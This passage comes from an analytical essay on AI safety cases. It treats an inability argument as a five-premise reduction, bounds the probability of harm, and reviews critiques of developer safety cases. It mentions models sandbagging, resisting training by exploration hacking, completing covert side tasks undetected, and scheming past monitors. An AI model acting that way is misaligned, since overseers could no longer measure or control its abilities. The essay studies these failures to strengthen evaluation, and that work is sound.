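2. By Identity, it would also have worked on the tested model.
3. By Tasks, somebody could adapt it for $100,000 or less to produce test answers worth at least 60%.
4. By Grading, the graders would give those answers at least 60%.
5. A method costing at most $1.1 million therefore reaches the threshold, which contradicts Elicitation.

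The third step is the reduction, which turns a way of causing harm into a way of passing the tests. The reduction has a small loss, so to be safe from teams that spend $1 million, the developer must rule out ways of passing the tests that cost up to $1.1 million.

Investigators who recovered the team's method could find out which statement had failed. If the method cost more than Budget allowed, Budget was false. If it didn't work on the tested model, Identity was false. Otherwise they could adapt it and run the tests. A score of 60% or more would refute Elicitation. A lower score would mean either Tasks or Grading was false, and other experts could determine which by marking the answers again. But people want to know that a statement is false before anyone builds a weapon, so outsiders need ways to challenge each one before then.

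### How outsiders could refute each statement

**Tasks.** A team would refute this statement if it did the expert's job with the model's help, using a method that did badly on the tests. Nobody should try this with a real weapon, so the testers would need a harmless project that requires the same skills.

Outside reviewers have already challenged a similar premise. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One premise was that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people, since ordinary oversight stops everyone else. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that harmful changes can get past ordinary controls without anyone hiding anything, and cited two accidents. In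 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion minimum for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage is a better counterexample, since it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. It shows that ordinary oversight can miss a single disastrous change, though not that an AI could cause such an outage at will.

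Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, relies on a different version of Tasks. Opus 5.5 shares several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, so the premise is that a model with these weaknesses can't replace the expert. A team could test this premise on a harmless project by trying to make up for the weaknesses with its own judgment or other software.

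**Elicitation.** Anyone with enough access to the model can refute this statement by getting a score of 60% within the budget. According to Goemans and colleagues, better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can greatly improve a model's performance. The evaluator's persistence can matter too. In Anthropic's work on the AES cipher, Claude at first stopped without improving the best attack, and succeeded only after a researcher had told it several times to look for new ideas. An evaluator who stopped at the first answer would have wrongly concluded that Claude couldn't improve the attack.

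The budget in the statement matters because evaluators usually spend much less than a determined team could. In one of Anthropic's automated biology tests, on designing RNA sequences, the model could use a million tokens of text, which cost about $50. A $1 million budget is 20,000 times larger. A developer could measure scores at several budgets and extrapolate. If a model scored 20% with $100 of effort, 30% with $1,000 and 40% with $10,000, the trend would reach 60% at $1 million. The Elicitation assumption would then probably be false, even though no test had come near the threshold.

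Sandbagging is harder to rule out. Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on examples of success, since a model hiding an ability should then improve. They concede that this can fail if the examples are poor, and Jang, Falck and colleagues have since built models that resist training by exploration hacking. Anthropic found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1 in its monitoring, but it reports that the model is among the best it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

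Sometimes the model passes the tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged the model likely unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the trend of earlier models. That judgment may be right, but it no longer rests on the model failing tests.

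Anthropic got a similar result when it tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful could run a covert influence campaign. The score was in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. The result is inconclusive about the harm, but an inability argument based on this test would still fail because Elicitation would be false.

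**Identity.** Developers test many versions of a model. Anthropic says its results come from the final version unless otherwise noted, but outside evaluators may get an earlier one. For example, METR's published evaluation of Mythos 5.2 describes September 2026 observations of a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR thought that version was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

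A developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights it tested, and an inspector could compare it with a hash of the weights on the developer's servers. Matching weights aren't enough, because a model with a web browser, long-term memory or a team of copies may be able to do things it couldn't do in the tests. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether "the model" included such additions. They also point out that under DeepMind's policy, a model's result below an alert threshold also covers models developed before the next regular test. Identity would have to cover those untested models too.

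Outsiders can test the Grading assumption by mixing answers from real experts with the model's answers and checking whether the graders recognize good work. The Budget assumption is hard for them to test because teams that want to build weapons don't disclose their spending. The developer can make Budget more likely to hold by raising the limit to $10 million, but it then has to defend the Elicitation assumption against methods that cost ten times as much.

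### Adding up the doubts

The reduction gives a simple bound on the chance of harm. If the harm can only occur when at least one of the five statements is false, its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities of being false. The model might also help someone build a new weapon in a way that doesn't involve replacing an expert, so the full bound is

P(harm) ≤ P(Tasks is false) + P(Grading is false) + P(Elicitation is false) + P(Identity is false) + P(Budget is false) + r,

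where the residual r is the probability of harm by any route that the argument doesn't cover.

If a developer is 98% sure of each of the five statements, the bound is 5 × 2% = 10%, plus r. This bound holds whether or not the statements are independent. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, so assuming independence barely lowers the figure. To get the bound down to 0.1%, the figure Clymer and colleagues gave as an example, the developer would have to be 99.98% sure of each statement and r would have to be zero.

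The true risk may be much lower, because a false statement doesn't mean that anyone will cause harm. If each statement, when false, would lead to harm at most one time in twenty, the 10% becomes 0.5%. But then the developer relies on an estimate of how many people want to build such weapons and can, as well as on the model's inability.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied this bound to a small part of the cyberattack template. The claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The argument had seven parts, each given an illustrative confidence of 60% to 90%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the bound gave no assurance. Multiplying the confidences, which assumes independence,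 gave about 17%. To be 95% sure of the whole claim by either method, the developer would need to be about 99.3% sure of every part.

They also noticed that a more thorough safety case can look worse, because each new claim adds some doubt. This happens only if people leave r out of the total. When a developer realizes that the graders might be wrong and adds Grading to the list, the model does not become more dangerous, and the doubt about the graders was already part of r.

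It is unclear where a figure like 98% would come from. For Grading, the developer could test the graders directly. If they correctly passed 150 good answers in a row, the developer could be 95% confident that they wrongly fail fewer than 2% of good answers. Elicitation is a single claim about one model, so there is no sample to draw on. Developers could instead record how often someone later refuted such a claim. If outsiders had refuted three of the last thirty such claims within a year, a developer would need a good reason to be 98% sure of the next one.

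Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their template because a numerical one would imply more rigor than the field has, although they hope future work will attach probabilities to claims. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also declined to give point estimates, since the pieces of evidence overlapped and people mainly disagreed about whether the tests measured the right thing.

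Another option is to count doubts, or "defeaters", instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which give the number of defeaters the developer has resolved out of the total, such as six out of eight. The count doesn't imply more knowledge than anyone has, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. A developer could also improve its count by listing doubts that are easy to answer.

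A developer can still use rough numbers to decide which assumptions to work on. Suppose its doubt is 20% about Tasks, 10% about Elicitation and 1% about each of the other three. Removing all doubt about those three would lower the bound by three percentage points, while halving the doubt about Tasks would lower it by ten.

### Combining two arguments

Cryptographers often can't decide which of two assumptions to trust, so they build a system that is secure if either one is true. They call this construction a combiner. Suppose Alice has two generators, G₁ and G₂, and isn't sure that either is pseudorandom. She picks an independent seed for each and sends

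c = m ⊕ G₁(k₁) ⊕ G₂(k₂).

An adversary with advantage ε against this scheme would break both generators. To attack G₁, a distinguisher takes a string w that is either an output of G₁ or truly random. It picks its own seed k₂ and encrypts a message with w ⊕ G₂(k₂). If w is random, the combined string is too, and the adversary can only guess. If w came from G₁, the adversary is attacking the real scheme. The distinguisher therefore has advantage ε against G₁, and the same method works against G₂. Bernstein's advice to use ML-KEM alongside an older system follows the same idea.

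If G₁ and G₂ are the same generator and Alice uses the same seed for both, the two strings cancel and she sends the message unencrypted. If she instead encrypts the message separately with each generator and sends both ciphertexts, an attacker only has to break one of them.

A developer can combine safety arguments in a similar way. Anthropic judged that its model had not reached CB-2, but it also put biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version. The inability argument is that the model can't replace the expert, and the control argument is that the safeguards would stop it from doing so. If either argument alone would rule out the harm, both must fail for the harm to occur.

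A second argument, like a second reviewer, helps most when it fails independently of the first. If each argument fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time if the failures are independent, but up to 10% if they coincide. Even partial dependence removes much of the benefit. Suppose each argument still fails 10% of the time overall, but a shared cause defeats both 5% of the time and they otherwise fail independently. Both then fail about 5.3% of the time, more than five times as often as with full independence.

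*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about defence in depth, the practice of using several protections in case some fail. It compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they could fail, because a technique can't back up another that fails in the same way. Inability and control arguments can both fail if a model is more capable than its tests suggest, since it may be able to replace the expert and may also be better at getting past safeguards.

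Clymer and colleagues suggest treating independent and shared failures separately. Developers can measure how often individual safeguards fail and calculate the risk that independent failures coincide. They then have to list possible causes of shared failure, such as a trick that fools every monitor, and argue that each is unlikely. The argument again depends on the list being complete.

The second argument also has to apply wherever the first one might fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. A control argument based on those filters would not have covered that traffic, however well the filters worked elsewhere.

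### Comparison with claims, arguments and evidence

The template by Goemans and colleagues uses claims-arguments-evidence notation, which draws a safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In principle, such a tree can be as strict as a reduction. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires every reasoning step to be deductive, though the premises need only be plausible. It treats the whole case as "an approximation to a deductively valid proof".

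The reduction adds a procedure for turning a harmful method into a failed premise and puts all the premises in one short list. But it has no place for evidence, so each of the five statements would need its own tree, with test results and expert opinions at the bottom. The two forms combine well, with the reduction at the top and claims, arguments and evidence below.

Assurance specialists published detailed criticism of AI safety cases in 2026, and a reduction would answer only part of it. Reviewing DeepMind's case took six people about four person-months. They found that its tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of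 Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A developer who had to write out the harm and Identity would have trouble leaving these terms vague.

The reviewers' broader objection is that black-box testing can't provide enough assurance for a high-stakes decision, however clearly the developer writes the argument. They also want evidence about how the company develops and manages its systems, as regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. A reduction can't supply that evidence. At best, it shows that the evidence is missing by making the resulting doubt about Tasks and Elicitation explicit.

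Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards, then remove or reduce them, and only then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. British regulators require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The sum bound doesn't address this requirement, so a developer could correctly prove that a risk is below 5% when a cheap filter would have halved it. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a document produced to gain approval. A developer could easily use a short proof with five premises in this way.

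Some of DeepMind's reviewers later took up this problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They worry that time pressure and AI-written documents are producing safety cases that look coherent but that nobody properly understands. They propose that whoever approves a deployment should have to show that they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. This requirement would be sensible for the reduction above, because a manager can check the five-step proof in a few minutes but needs to know a good deal about biology to judge whether Tasks is plausible.

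### Omissions and convenient assumptions

The residual r may be the largest term in the bound, and it is the hardest to estimate. Goemans and colleagues say uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes completeness an explicit claim. In its argument about misaligned models, claim 7 of 8 is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating the claim explicitly lets critics challenge it directly, but doesn't make it easier to support.

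An earlier Anthropic report shows how a safety argument can miss a route to harm. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR reviewed the argument and objected that AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it. It also found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of later evidence, including its own tests.

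Developers could roughly estimate how many routes to harm they have missed by asking outsiders to list routes before seeing the company's list, as DeepMind's reviewers recommend. Suppose each side lists 20 routes. If 16 appear on both lists, a standard method for estimating animal populations gives an estimate of 20 × 20 / 16 = 25 routes in total, of which the two sides have found 24. If only five appear on both, the estimate is 80, of which they have found 35. The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every route is equally easy to think of. Since some routes are much harder to think of than others, the real number is probably higher.

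Developers can also choose assumptions because they are easy to defend. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on. The reduction makes this easier to notice, because harder tests make Elicitation more plausible but Tasks less plausible. But the developer still writes the definition of harm, and a narrower definition makes every later step easier.

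Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's definitions have become more detailed. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both judgments can be true, because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing any of its experts. The detailed definition may well be better, since it is easier to test. But the reduction above would exclude that kind of help from its definition of harm, so any catastrophe resulting from such help would fall under r.

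Cryptographers limit this problem by publishing a definition of security before people try to break the scheme. A developer could similarly publish its definition of harm, its tests and its thresholds before it has a model to test. If it later changed a definition, it could report the results under both versions for at least one release. Readers could then tell whether a model had passed because it lacked the ability or because the developer had changed the threshold.
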